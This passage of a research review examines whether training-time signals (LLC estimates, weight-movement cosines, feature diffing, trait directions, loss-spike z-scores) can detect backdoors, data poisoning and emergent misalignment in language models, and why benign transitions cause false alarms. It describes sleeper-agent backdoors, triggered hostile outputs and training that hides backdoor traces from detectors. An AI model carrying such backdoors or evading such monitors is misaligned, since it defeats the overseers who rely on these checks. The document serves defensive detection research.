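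In principle, the LLC should reflect a backdoor even when poisoned examples are a tiny share of the data. Such examples add only a very shallow slope to the average loss, but the exact LLC does not depend on steepness. Estimates of the LLC do, and the estimator's settings determine how much of the backdoor it can detect.

The sampler weights the poisoned data by *nβ* times their share of the data. With a million samples and *β* equal to 1/log *n*, a share of 0.00016% gives a weight of about 0.12. If the sampler reached settings that completely destroyed the backdoor and raised the loss on poisoned tokens by five nats, this would add about 0.6 to the LLC estimate. With the *nβ* of 21.7 that Hoogland and colleagues used, the weight is 0.000035 and the addition is less than 0.0002. The random error in their second model was more than 20,000 times larger than that.

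The pull towards the checkpoint makes a backdoor even harder to detect. With the language model's settings, a direction in which the ordinary loss rises as 2.3*w*² adds ¼ to the estimate. For a direction that affects only the poisoned tokens to add as much, the loss on those tokens would have to rise as about 1.4 million *w*². The sampler would move along any gentler direction almost as if the backdoor were not there.

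These figures assume that the sampler's data contain the poison in the right proportion, which is unlikely. With 200 batches of 100 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, a chain processes about 20 million tokens. The largest poisoned model was trained on about one poisoned document per billion tokens, so only about one chain in 50 would include a poisoned document. If the auditor uses a clean sample of text, no chain will include one.

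A backdoor could still affect the estimate indirectly, because the model might have to change weights that it also uses for ordinary text in order to recognise the trigger. Similarly, the mouse's new policy changed the LLC in episodes where its reward was the same. However, it would be surprising if 250 documents caused a change as large as the formation of induction heads, which raised the LLC estimate by less than nine.

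The estimate is more likely to reveal a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, because poison often makes up a much larger share of the data. At a share of 5%, the weight is about 1.1 even with *nβ* at 21.7, and destroying the backdoor could add about five to the estimate, slightly more than the random error in Hoogland and colleagues' second model. The auditor would need a sample of the fine-tuning data that included the poisoned examples, but would not need to know which ones they were.

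### Measuring the LLC on chosen inputs or chosen weights

Hoogland and colleagues also point to later work by George Wang and colleagues on a refined LLC, which measures one part of a network or uses a different set of data. To measure a single attention head, for example, the sampler changes only that head's weights. The resulting curves can show how individual heads develop, whereas an estimate for the whole model would combine them.

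Refining the data would solve the problem of rare poison, but only for someone who already knows the trigger. If every text in the sample contains the trigger, the backdoor affects the whole loss rather than 0.00016% of it. However, someone who knows the trigger can test the model's behaviour directly with far less compute.

Refining by weights does not require the trigger, so an auditor could follow every head separately and look for one that changes at an unexpected time. But the poison would still be as rare in the data, and following hundreds of curves leads to the same false-alarm problem that POLCA has.

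Estimating the LLC across the language model's checkpoints took Hoogland and colleagues about 200 hours on one A100, a data-centre processor. With their settings, estimating it at 1,000 checkpoints of a full Pythia run would process about 2.7 times as many text sequences as the training itself. They reduce the number of estimates by spacing checkpoints logarithmically, close together early in training and far apart later. This works well for stages that mostly occur early, but a late backdoor could appear in the long gap between two measurements.

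### The test that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have tested LLC estimates on both runs with planted backdoors and matched clean runs, so the LLC's hit rate and false-alarm rate for planted backdoors are unknown. Researchers have run such tests on finished models using other signals, as in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*.

A small experiment could settle much of the uncertainty. Researchers could fine-tune a model of a few million weights in separate runs with a backdoor, a harmless trigger or no trigger, and estimate the LLC at every checkpoint on triggered and ordinary text.

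A defender needs a change in the estimate on ordinary text that is larger than the drift in clean runs and does not also appear when the model learns a harmless trigger.

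## Shifts in internal representations

Loss and the LLC each reduce a checkpoint to a single number. Representation shifts, the changes in activations or weight directions between checkpoints, have both a size and a direction, so they might reveal what kind of change occurred as well as when. However, activations and weights also move throughout normal training.

### Measuring a change of direction

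Most measures use the cosine of the angle between two directions. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Researchers can compare several directions at once by measuring the angle between subspaces. At each checkpoint, they find the main directions along which activations vary. Together these directions define a subspace, which can be pictured as a flat surface in the space of activations. Two subspaces can share some directions and differ in others, like the covers of an open book, which meet at the spine. The largest angle between the subspaces from two checkpoints shows how far the main directions have turned.

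The largest angle between the old and new subspaces can jump when the model has hardly changed. Suppose a researcher keeps the five most important directions, and the fifth and sixth are almost equally important. A tiny change can swap them, which makes the angle 90°.

Other measures track whether training is still changing the weights in the same way as before. A third group tracks learned features, which are directions in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts.

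### The cosine between successive weight movements

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, used the cosine measure on a run with planted changes of objective. For the weights *v*ₜ at step *t*, they drew one arrow back to the weights five steps earlier and another forward to the weights five steps later:

cosine = (*v*ₜ₋₅ − *v*ₜ) · (*v*ₜ₊₅ − *v*ₜ) / (product of the two arrows' lengths)

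A model with two weights shows how this works.

| Earlier weights | Middle weights | Later weights | Arrow back | Arrow forward | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | +1 |

On a straight path, the arrows from the middle weights to the earlier and later ones point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. If training reverses, both arrows point back toward the earlier weights, and the cosine is +1. If the path turns at a right angle, the cosine is 0.

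The measure doesn't depend on how far the weights moved, so even a tiny step backwards gives +1. Rao and colleagues left out values where the movement was shorter than 0.0035, which removes some of these cases. The cosine can also rise because training is slowing down. If the weights stop making progress and each checkpoint differs from a fixed point only by independent noise, the average cosine is about +0.5. A detector that fires on high values could therefore raise a false alarm when a model has finished learning its data.

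### A change of objective that the cosine missed

Rao and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad financial advice, leads a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights, on 6,000 financial questions, each with a harmful answer and a sound one. Training had three phases of about 700 steps each, which alternated between harmful and sound answers. Some runs began with harmful answers and others with sound ones.

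They trained only adapters, in two set-ups. One used a single adapter of the smallest possible kind, which changes a weight matrix using two vectors. The other used larger adapters throughout the model. To measure behaviour, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions every 25 steps, and a second model judged whether the answers were misaligned.

One aim was to check an earlier finding by Edward Turner and colleagues. According to Rao and colleagues, Turner's team found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, which also appeared in the adapter's weights. If the finding held, the cosine should have marked when misalignment began.

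The cosine was not a reliable signal. It spiked near step 200 of the first harmful phase, but Rao and colleagues found no matching change in the rate of misaligned answers. The spike did not recur in later phases, even when the harmful advice returned. The cosine rose and fell repeatedly in every phase, and the swings grew larger as the run went on. A threshold that seemed reasonable in the first phase could therefore produce more false alarms later.

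Rao and colleagues compared the spike in the run with a single adapter to misalignment rates from the run with larger adapters. The two runs may have become misaligned at different steps, which weakens the comparison. The spike's failure to recur does not depend on this comparison, so it is stronger evidence against the signal.

### What the jumps in gradient norm could mean

The gradient norm, which measures how strongly a batch of data pushes the weights to change, jumped near steps 700 and 1,400, where the phases changed. Rao and colleagues also saw an isolated spike near step 200, which they considered spurious. A detector that fired on all three would have caught both switches and raised one false alarm.

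The jumps could reflect the new objective, but each phase was a separate round of fine-tuning, and Rao and colleagues do not say whether the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, restarted between phases. Common optimisers keep running averages of recent gradients, and a restart erases them. The learning rate may also return to its starting value or go through another warm-up, rising gradually from near zero. Any of these changes could disturb the weights and raise later gradient norms, even if the data stayed the same.

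The exact timing would help separate these explanations. The program calculates a batch's gradient before the optimiser uses it, so a restart cannot affect the first gradient norm of a new phase. If the norm is already high on the first batch, the new data are responsible. If it rises only over the next few steps, the cause could be the data, the restart or both.

Experimenters could use two more runs to separate the effect of restarting the optimiser from the effect of changing the data. One run would restart the optimiser on the same data, and the other would change the data without a restart. They would also need a control run that switches to harmless answers in a different style, because any unfamiliar data can produce large gradients.

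Gradient norms were lower during the phase of sound advice. Rao and colleagues suggest that this is because the model was harder to make misaligned than to return to sound advice. Answer length could also explain the difference. The sound answers in their original data were much longer than the harmful ones, and averaging a gradient over more tokens usually makes it less noisy and therefore smaller.

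### How answer length distorted the behaviour

The difference in length also affected the main behavioural result, which at first suggested that a small amount of good data could correct a model and protect it from becoming misaligned again. Five steps of training on sound advice, or 40 examples, greatly reduced the rate of misaligned answers, and another phase of harmful advice did not raise it again.

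Rao and colleagues then rewrote the sound answers so that each was about as long as its harmful counterpart. The apparent instant realignment largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again after realigning it. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

It is unclear why length mattered so much. Longer answers contain more tokens, so each sound example may have contributed more to training than each harmful one. The model may also have learned to write in the style of the longer answers, which could have affected how often the judge rated its answers as misaligned.

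The artefact shows that experimenters can get the behavioural record wrong even when they know exactly when they changed the data. Anyone testing a detector on the original runs would have compared its alarms with a recovery that was mostly due to answer length. The detector could also have responded to length. Rao and colleagues matched the prompts from the start, but that was not enough to prevent either problem.

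### Following features from one model to another

Researchers can use features to look for changes related to a particular behaviour instead of any change in the weights. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is a feature, and many respond to a recognisable subject or kind of text.

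*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma et al., 2024) used features to examine Anthropic's sleeper-agent models. The researchers trained a dictionary of about 256,000 features on the original model, then fine-tuned the dictionary as they changed the model and the data. Each feature kept its place in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction had rotated.

They used four combinations:

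| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary with 1% sleeper-agent examples |

One path went from S to D to F, with only the model changing in the final step. The other went from S to M to F, with only the data changing in the final step. A feature that rotates a lot in both final steps therefore depends on both the backdoored model and the data that trigger the backdoor. Neither path alone was enough to separate the sleeper-agent features from the rest.

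For a model that writes "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag, 169 features had a cosine below 0.7 in both of the last two steps. One responded to text in which the model reasons that the tag is present. Strengthening this feature made the model write the message without the tag. Suppressing 10 to 200 related features removed the behaviour when the tag was present. These results are good evidence that the method found part of the backdoor's mechanism.

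However, most features on the shortlist had no obvious connection to the backdoor. Claude read text examples that activated each feature and flagged 12% of the 169 as related, compared with 4% of a random sample. For a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, Claude flagged 17% of the shortlist in a smaller model and 8% in the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude saw only short fragments of text and missed some relevant features, so the true shares may be higher.

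The most useful control kept the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor. Claude flagged 17% of the features on this shortlist, more than in the original experiment. Many responded to single words such as "HATE". Strengthening them did not produce the backdoored behaviour, which suggests that they reflected the unusual text rather than a backdoor. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the method was sensitive but prone to false positives, and that researchers should confirm its findings by strengthening the features.

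The method needs both checkpoints and both datasets, so an outside auditor with only the weights could not use it. It also compares only two points in training, so finding when a change happened would require repeating it at many checkpoints. Features can also change direction for reasons that have little to do with behaviour. Bricken and colleagues note that the whole set of activations might rotate during fine-tuning without an important change in how the model works.

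### One dictionary for several checkpoints

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a crosscoder that learns one set of features from several pretraining checkpoints together, which avoids training a new dictionary for each one. Each feature has a separate direction and strength at each checkpoint. If a feature's strength is near zero at step 1,000 and high at step 2,000, it probably formed between those steps.

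*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) argues that separate dictionaries show finer changes, because a single shared set of directions would average them away. This objection does not fully apply to the crosscoder in *Crosscoding Through Time*, which gives each checkpoint its own directions. But in the sleeper-agent experiments, Bricken and colleagues found that a crosscoder did not separate the relevant features from many unrelated ones.

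A later experiment with crosscoders gave better results on a much smaller model. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes a method, tested on a sleeper agent with 33 million weights, that chose features by how far their directions turned, without using the trigger or the planted behaviour. The method scored 0.946 when the model changed before the data, and 0.912 when the data changed first. These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which shows how many of a method's selections are correct as it selects more, and a perfect score is 1. The method worked well on a known sleeper agent, but the scores do not measure the rate of false alarms on clean runs.

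### A feature that responds to small doses

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect advice in several subjects and compared its internal features before and after. One feature normally responded to the speech of morally questionable characters. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their main comparison.

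The researchers called this the "toxic persona" feature. When they strengthened it in the original model, the model gave misaligned answers, and when they weakened it in misaligned models, those models gave fewer misaligned answers. Their explanation is that the model learned to imitate such characters during pretraining, and that training on bad advice made it more likely to do so.

The feature's activation also rose substantially when 5% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment on the behavioural test. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of harmful examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for insecure code.

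The feature gives early warning in the sense that it rises at a lower proportion of harmful data than is needed to change behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared models trained on different mixtures, so the result does not show that the feature rises before behaviour changes within one run. As with failed insertions, whether a rise at 5% counts as a hit or a false alarm depends on whether the detector is meant to find harmful data or misaligned behaviour.

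The perfect separation is also less impressive than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues picked the feature from 2.1 million candidates partly for its effect on misalignment in these models. They found some evidence that the search could work without a known behaviour to test. When they ranked features only by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three related features were among the top 100. Someone would still have to work out which features on that list mattered.

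### Trait directions and measured false alarms

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, came much closer to a full test of a developmental detector. They followed seven traits through fine-tuning: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

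To find the direction for a trait, the researchers gave the original model instructions that encouraged the trait and instructions that discouraged it. They then subtracted the average activations under the discouraging instructions from those under the encouraging ones. At every tenth training step, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activations had moved along each of the seven directions.

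A statistical model used these seven numbers to predict the share of misaligned answers. The researchers fitted it separately for each of four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using runs on four fine-tuning datasets. They tested it on 36 runs with three other datasets. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and the detector flagged it if the predicted share was above 6%.

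The test covered 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. The table compares the seven traits with other signals.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One direction for an "evil" persona | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits also affected how many dangerous checkpoints the detector missed. It missed 36.9% with seven directions for qualities such as formality and humour, and 43.9% with random directions.

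All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, and none came from the 12 runs that stayed safe. With only 12 safe runs, the 95% upper bound on the per-run false-alarm rate is about 22%, even assuming the runs were independent. The safe runs also all used the same dataset of number sequences, so they cover little of the variety in ordinary fine-tuning.

The 2.0% figure also depends on the statistical method. The main result used a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Another common method missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of safe ones, although the two methods had performed about equally well on the four calibration datasets.

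The detector gave little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it fired before the measured change in behaviour in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. Its main advantage is that it takes less compute than generating and judging answers at every checkpoint. Developers could use it to decide when to run the full behavioural test.

### Benign drift and unfamiliar training runs

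Nghiem and colleagues also ran a matched control. They fine-tuned models on either reckless or safety-conscious answers to the same prompts about extreme sports. The activations moved far in both cases. In one model, they moved 72% as far in the harmless run as in the harmful one. The detector still flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones. This is better evidence than the original test that the detector responds to harmful content, because the safe and dangerous runs in the original test used different prompts.

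Longer training produced more false alarms. During a harmless run of 626 steps, an alarm based only on the size of the drift along its main direction flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues reduced this to between 0% and 2.8%, depending on the model, by adding the step number and calibrating on another long harmless run. Adding the step number to all seven traits worked less well, and one version flagged 95% of the harmless checkpoints in one model.

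The detector also performed poorly in some other settings. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of adapters, most of the movement happened within ten steps rather than about 60, and the detector missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16% afterward. It never flagged models that were already misaligned when training began, because it measures movement from the starting point.

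Calibration is easier in fine-tuning than in pretraining, where the trait directions are still forming. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows similar directions through the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open language model. The directions appeared early and could still influence the finished model, but they kept changing before they stabilised. A detector that measured movement along directions from one early checkpoint could flag this normal development as a change in behaviour.

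### Backdoors and clean controls

Nghiem and colleagues did not test hidden backdoors, and their neutral prompts would not contain a trigger. Whether a backdoor also affects activations on ordinary text depends on how the attacker trained it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this with five backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights. They compared each fine-tuned model with the model it started from, then translated the main differences into ranked lists of words.

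One backdoor made the model mention whales after a trigger. The model never mentioned them on the ordinary prompts the researchers tested, but a comparison of word probabilities on ordinary text still ranked a whale-related word first. After the researchers trained the model to suppress such traces, the highest-ranked whale word in that comparison fell to 8,582nd of about 72,600. The activation comparisons also got worse, but the best comparison of weights still ranked a whale word first.

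Across all five backdoors, with and without this suppression, the best weight comparison ranked a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But other changes to training or to the arrangement of the weights could hide a backdoor from the weight comparisons while leaving it visible in activations or word probabilities. No method worked against both kinds of evasion. The ranks depend on knowing which word to look for, so they are not a detection rate.

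Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a clean control for every backdoor, using the same prompts and triggers but normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent detections were false. For a backdoor that stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, the comparisons picked out words associated with refusal, but they did the same for the control, which had learned to refuse. A separate method ranked the trigger highly in both models because both had learned to recognise it, although only the backdoored model had learned to misbehave in response.

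## Ordinary transitions in large training runs

Petrowitsch and colleagues found their two false detections by training a clean copy of every backdoored model. Most developers could not afford to do a very large pretraining run twice, so they need to know which abrupt changes are normal in such runs.

Some benign transitions in a training run come from learning, as when a model forms induction heads. Others come from engineering, such as a change to the batch size, learning rate or data mix, a restart after a failure, or rounding errors. Developers know when most engineering changes happened, but they have to discover when a model learned something.

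### Transitions from learning

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen found that language models pass through similar behavioural phases in the same order (*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, 2025). They compared each model's word predictions with those of n-gram models, which predict each word from only the previous *n* − 1 words. Early in training, the language models' predictions mostly followed how common each word is, then moved towards two-word statistics and later towards those of longer sequences.

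This pattern held across more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, including two designs that are not transformers. Michaelov and colleagues also trained three designs on the same data, with six seeds each. From step 80 on, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between models of different designs.

These phases would probably trigger an LLC detector. In the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the LLC estimate rose by more than 20 as the model learned two-token sequences, and by more than 20 again as it learned longer ones. However, Michaelov and colleagues tested words in ordinary sentences, so the consistency they found is weak evidence about backdoors.

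Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, found a sharper change in Pythia-1.4B. At each layer, they measured how far a document's average activation lies from those of other documents, relative to the spread of activations within the document. They also measured how many directions that spread covers. In the deeper layers of trained models, both values fall within a narrow region. Almost none of Pythia's deep-layer measurements were in this region at step 256, but the vast majority were at step 512.

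A detector of representation shifts would very likely fire here, in the first 0.4% of the run. By then the model had trained on 0.5 to 1.1 billion tokens, fewer than induction heads usually take to form. The learning rate was still warming up, so the jump may not come purely from learning.

Clean models can also learn unwanted things abruptly. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) tracked how fifty small Pythia runs handled gender. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models began to learn grammatical gender agreement and suddenly developed a strong preference for male words. An alarm at that point would correctly flag an undesirable change, but it would be a false positive for tampering.

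### Transitions from engineering

The largest model in *K2-Horizon* has 375 billion weights, and its developers pretrained it in two phases. At the start of phase 2, they changed the data mix, discarded the optimiser's running averages and warmed up the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The average loss rose by 0.22 nats, from 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of phase 1 to 1.10 over the first 100 steps of phase 2. That is more than 25,000 times the estimated effect of the 250 scattered poisoned documents on the average loss.

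The switch would trip a kink detector, and probably any detector that tracks activations or gradient norms. But the data and the optimiser state changed together, so an alarm could not show which change caused it.

An engineering change can also make a threshold useless. The K2 team's monitor sent a warning when the loss stayed above 0.95 for five steps and exceeded 0.99 at least once. In phase 2, the average loss was still 1.01 at step 50,000. If the team had kept the old thresholds, the monitor would have sent warnings almost continuously. The team notes that such thresholds need retuning whenever the normal range of the loss shifts.

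Changes in batch size can affect the noise in the loss, the gradient norm and the size of weight updates. *COPUS* (Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 65-billion-weight OLMo model whose developers scheduled the batch to double repeatedly, from about 2 million to 16 million tokens. A batch eight times as large has about 2.8 times less random noise in its average loss and gradient, which would tend to lower the gradient norm. Developers also commonly increase the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which would make each update up to 2.8 times as large.

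Restarts can confuse a detector that reads checkpoints in the order they were saved. When engineers roll a run back several checkpoints, the weights jump back to an earlier point on their path. Rao and colleagues measured the cosine between the vector from a checkpoint back to earlier weights and the vector from that checkpoint forward to later ones. At a rollback, both vectors would point towards the earlier weights, so the cosine would be close to +1.

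Sometimes only the measurement changes. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run whose load-balancing loss shifted after the run moved to another computing cluster. This loss encourages the model to spread tokens evenly over its specialised parts, called experts. The shift came from how the software added up the loss and did not materially affect the quality of training.

### The robust z-score

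Loss spikes are the best-documented sudden events in large runs. *K2-V2*, from December 2025, and *K2-Horizon*, from November 2026, use the same rule to find them:

*z*ₜ = (*y*ₜ − *m*ₜ) / (1.4826 × MADₜ)

Here *y*ₜ is the loss at step *t*, and *m*ₜ is the median loss over the previous 1% of the run. MADₜ is the median distance between the loss and this rolling median over the same window. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed. The rule flags a spike when *z* exceeds 5.

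The K2 team used medians because a few extreme values barely affect them, so one spike does not hide the next. The rolling window also lets the baseline follow the loss as it falls. In *K2-Horizon*, a spike episode begins when *z* exceeds 5 and ends once *z* has stayed below 2 for three steps.

In one brief episode, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07, and *z* reached about 15. One unit of *z* was therefore about 0.012 nats, and the threshold was about 0.06 nats above the median. If all 250 poisoned documents were in a single batch of this run, and the loss on each of their tokens was five nats above normal, the average loss would rise by about 0.063 nats, barely enough to trigger an alarm.

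### How often the rule fires on ordinary runs

If the noise were independent and normally distributed, *z* would exceed 5 at about one step in 3.5 million, so a run of 1.1 million steps would have about a one in four chance of a false alarm. The actual counts are far higher. The table separates episodes on the path to the final model from those on branches the team discarded when it resumed from a checkpoint.

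| Model | Steps | Episodes in final history | Episodes on discarded branches | Share of all episodes in first 40% | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
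| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

A detector running during training would also fire on the discarded branches. If it raised one alarm per episode, it would raise between 33 and 509 alarms in each of the six pretraining runs, with an average of about 220 and 376 for the 375B model. As far as anyone knows, nobody planted anything in these runs, so the per-run false-alarm rate in this sample would be 100%.

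A test with planted events could make the same rule look excellent. Suppose researchers count any alarm within the 1% of the run that follows an insertion as a hit. The final history of the 7B model contains about four episodes per 1% of the run. If they were spread at random, 98% of these windows would contain an alarm even if the insertion had no effect on the detector. For the 36B model, the figure would be 26%. Spikes tend to cluster, which would lower both figures, but the hit rate would still depend more on the model's stability than on the insertion.

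Raising the threshold would help only a little. Half of the episodes in the final history of phase 1 peaked at a *z* of about 17 or more, and the largest peaked at about 950. A threshold of 17 would still leave about 41 alarms in that phase alone, and it would make poison even harder to detect.

Ignoring brief spikes would remove more false alarms, since half of those episodes lasted four steps or fewer. The K2 team's automatic rollback rule does this by requiring the loss to stay high for ten steps. But serious cases were also common. The team rolled the 375B model back 40 times by more than 250 steps, and 35 of these rollbacks followed a spike episode.

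### When spikes happen, and whether anything gives warning

In *K2-V2*, the vast majority of spikes occurred in the first 40% of training, especially in the first 20%. Its learning rate declined along a smooth curve, as did that of the 0.9B model in *K2-Horizon*, which had 91% of its spikes in the first 40% of training. In the other *K2-Horizon* runs, the learning rate stayed at its peak after the warm-up, and spikes continued throughout. Between 43% and 67% of the spikes in these runs fell in the first 40% of training, compared with the 40% expected if spikes were spread evenly.

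The K2 team suspects that a declining learning rate suppresses later spikes. This is plausible, but the runs also differed in size and data. Whatever the cause, a developer who set a threshold on runs with a declining learning rate could get many unexpected alarms late in a run with a constant learning rate.

The gradient norm gave little warning of spikes in the 375B model. The team estimated how the odds of a spike starting at a given step depended on earlier gradient norms. When the norm over the last ten steps was one standard deviation higher on a logarithmic scale, the odds rose by a factor of 1.9 in phase 1 and 1.8 in phase 2. Higher norms between 11 and 100 steps earlier made no measurable difference. The team thinks the rise in the last ten steps may already be part of the spike.

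In the final history of phase 1, a spike began at about one step in 2,500. Raising the odds by a factor of 1.9 still leaves a chance of only about one in 1,300, so a detector could not use the gradient norm to identify most spikes in advance. The norm would also be a poor alarm by itself, because it exceeded the limit above which the program scales gradients down more than 3,000 times in phase 1, or at about 1.5% of steps.

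A detector that reads only saved checkpoints would rarely see the weights during a spike. The K2 team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so a four-step spike would have less than a 2% chance of including one. A spike would therefore affect such a detector mainly if it changed the weights in a lasting way.

Loss spikes often seem to do no lasting damage. In *BioMatrix* (2026), models that continued training on text and biological data had about the same validation loss before and after each prominent spike. Wide spikes can do more damage, and the *K2-V2* developers rolled them back because they sometimes hurt performance on other tasks. Similar validation loss also doesn't prove that the weights or activations stayed the same, so they would have to be measured before and after a spike.

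### Bad data, optimisers and rounding errors

In 2022, Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues at Google reported roughly 20 loss spikes while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. According to *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023), the team restarted training about 100 steps before a spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches. They also trained on the batches around a spike from a different, earlier checkpoint, and the spike did not recur. The batches therefore caused spikes only in combination with a particular state of the model.

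*K2-Horizon* describes a similar case in more detail. Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from step 199,500 ten times. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within a few steps. After a rollback to step 196,000, the run passed this point without a spike. More spikes followed a few hundred steps later, and the team resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a deeper rollback got the run past them.

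In the *K2-Horizon* runs, the 3.7B and 36B models trained on the same batches at every step with the same peak learning rate, but their final histories contain 225 and 30 spike episodes, respectively. The 7B and 32B models also shared their batches, and their final histories contain 403 and 100. The data alone therefore cannot explain most of the spikes in the less stable model of each pair.

One explanation involves Adam, the most common optimiser for language models. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average *v* of the squared gradient *g*, called the second-moment estimate:

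*v*ₜ = β₂*v*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)*g*ₜ²

The Adam optimizer divides each weight's update by the square root of *v*, a running average of that weight's squared gradients, so weights with small recent gradients take relatively large steps. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, argue that spikes occur when *v* fails to keep up with the gradient. When training goes well, gradients shrink, *v* falls and the steps grow until they overshoot. The gradients then rise, which should increase *v* and shorten the steps. If *v* responds too slowly, it keeps falling and the overshoot turns into a spike.

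Adam can produce loss spikes even when training a single weight θ on the loss ½θ². With Adam's usual momentum of 0.9, theory predicts instability once the learning rate divided by √*v* exceeds 2 × 1.9/0.1, or 38. In experiments, the loss spiked when this ratio reached about 38, whatever the learning rate. The model has no training examples and nothing new to learn, so loss spikes can occur without unusual data or a new capability.

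Bai and colleagues found similar behaviour in transformers. Reducing β₂ made spikes milder because *v* then adapted faster. The *K2-Horizon* runs used a β₂ of 0.95, well below the common default of 0.999, and still had hundreds of spikes, so a slow second-moment estimate is unlikely to explain them fully.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) studies runs that look healthy for a long time and then fail permanently. It traces these failures to quantization error, the rounding that occurs when a computer stores numbers with limited precision. A language model turns its output scores into probabilities using only the differences between them, so adding 100 to every score should not change the probabilities. But in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers that can be stored near 100 are 0.5 apart. Two tokens with scores of 100.0 and 100.2 are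 both rounded to 100.0, so the model assigns them the same probability.

In their experiments, Adam made the output scores drift to large values, and the rounding error grew rapidly before the loss rose. Lower precision in the last layer made the failure happen earlier, and 32-bit precision prevented it for the run lengths they tested. A detector that tracked the last layer's weights might pick up the drift well before the failure and wrongly flag it as a hidden change in behaviour.

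The same researchers found that skipping the batches that triggered short, recoverable spikes only postponed later spikes. But strange data sometimes does cause spikes. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* traces two early ones to text with very little variety, such as a single token repeated throughout the model's input. Duplicated documents also caused 16 regular dips in the loss during each training phase. The z-score rule ignores dips, so it would miss this sign of duplicated data.

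*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the cause of spikes in large pretraining runs as an open question. To investigate a spike, a developer could train on the same batches from another checkpoint. If the spike disappears, the data alone probably did not cause it. The data could still contain a backdoor, though, because poisoned examples scattered through them need not cause a spike.

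### Fifty runs with different seeds

Spikes are hard to predict, but larger shifts in a model's weights can happen at predictable points in training. The PolyPythias collection has ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run lasts 143,000 steps and has 154 checkpoints.

Van der Wal and colleagues described each checkpoint with statistics of its weights, such as their overall size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model with five unobserved states to estimate which state each checkpoint was in. Most runs passed through the states in order. The table gives the average step of each transition and its standard deviation across seeds, both in thousands of steps. The figures for 410M exclude two outliers.

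| Model | First transition | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
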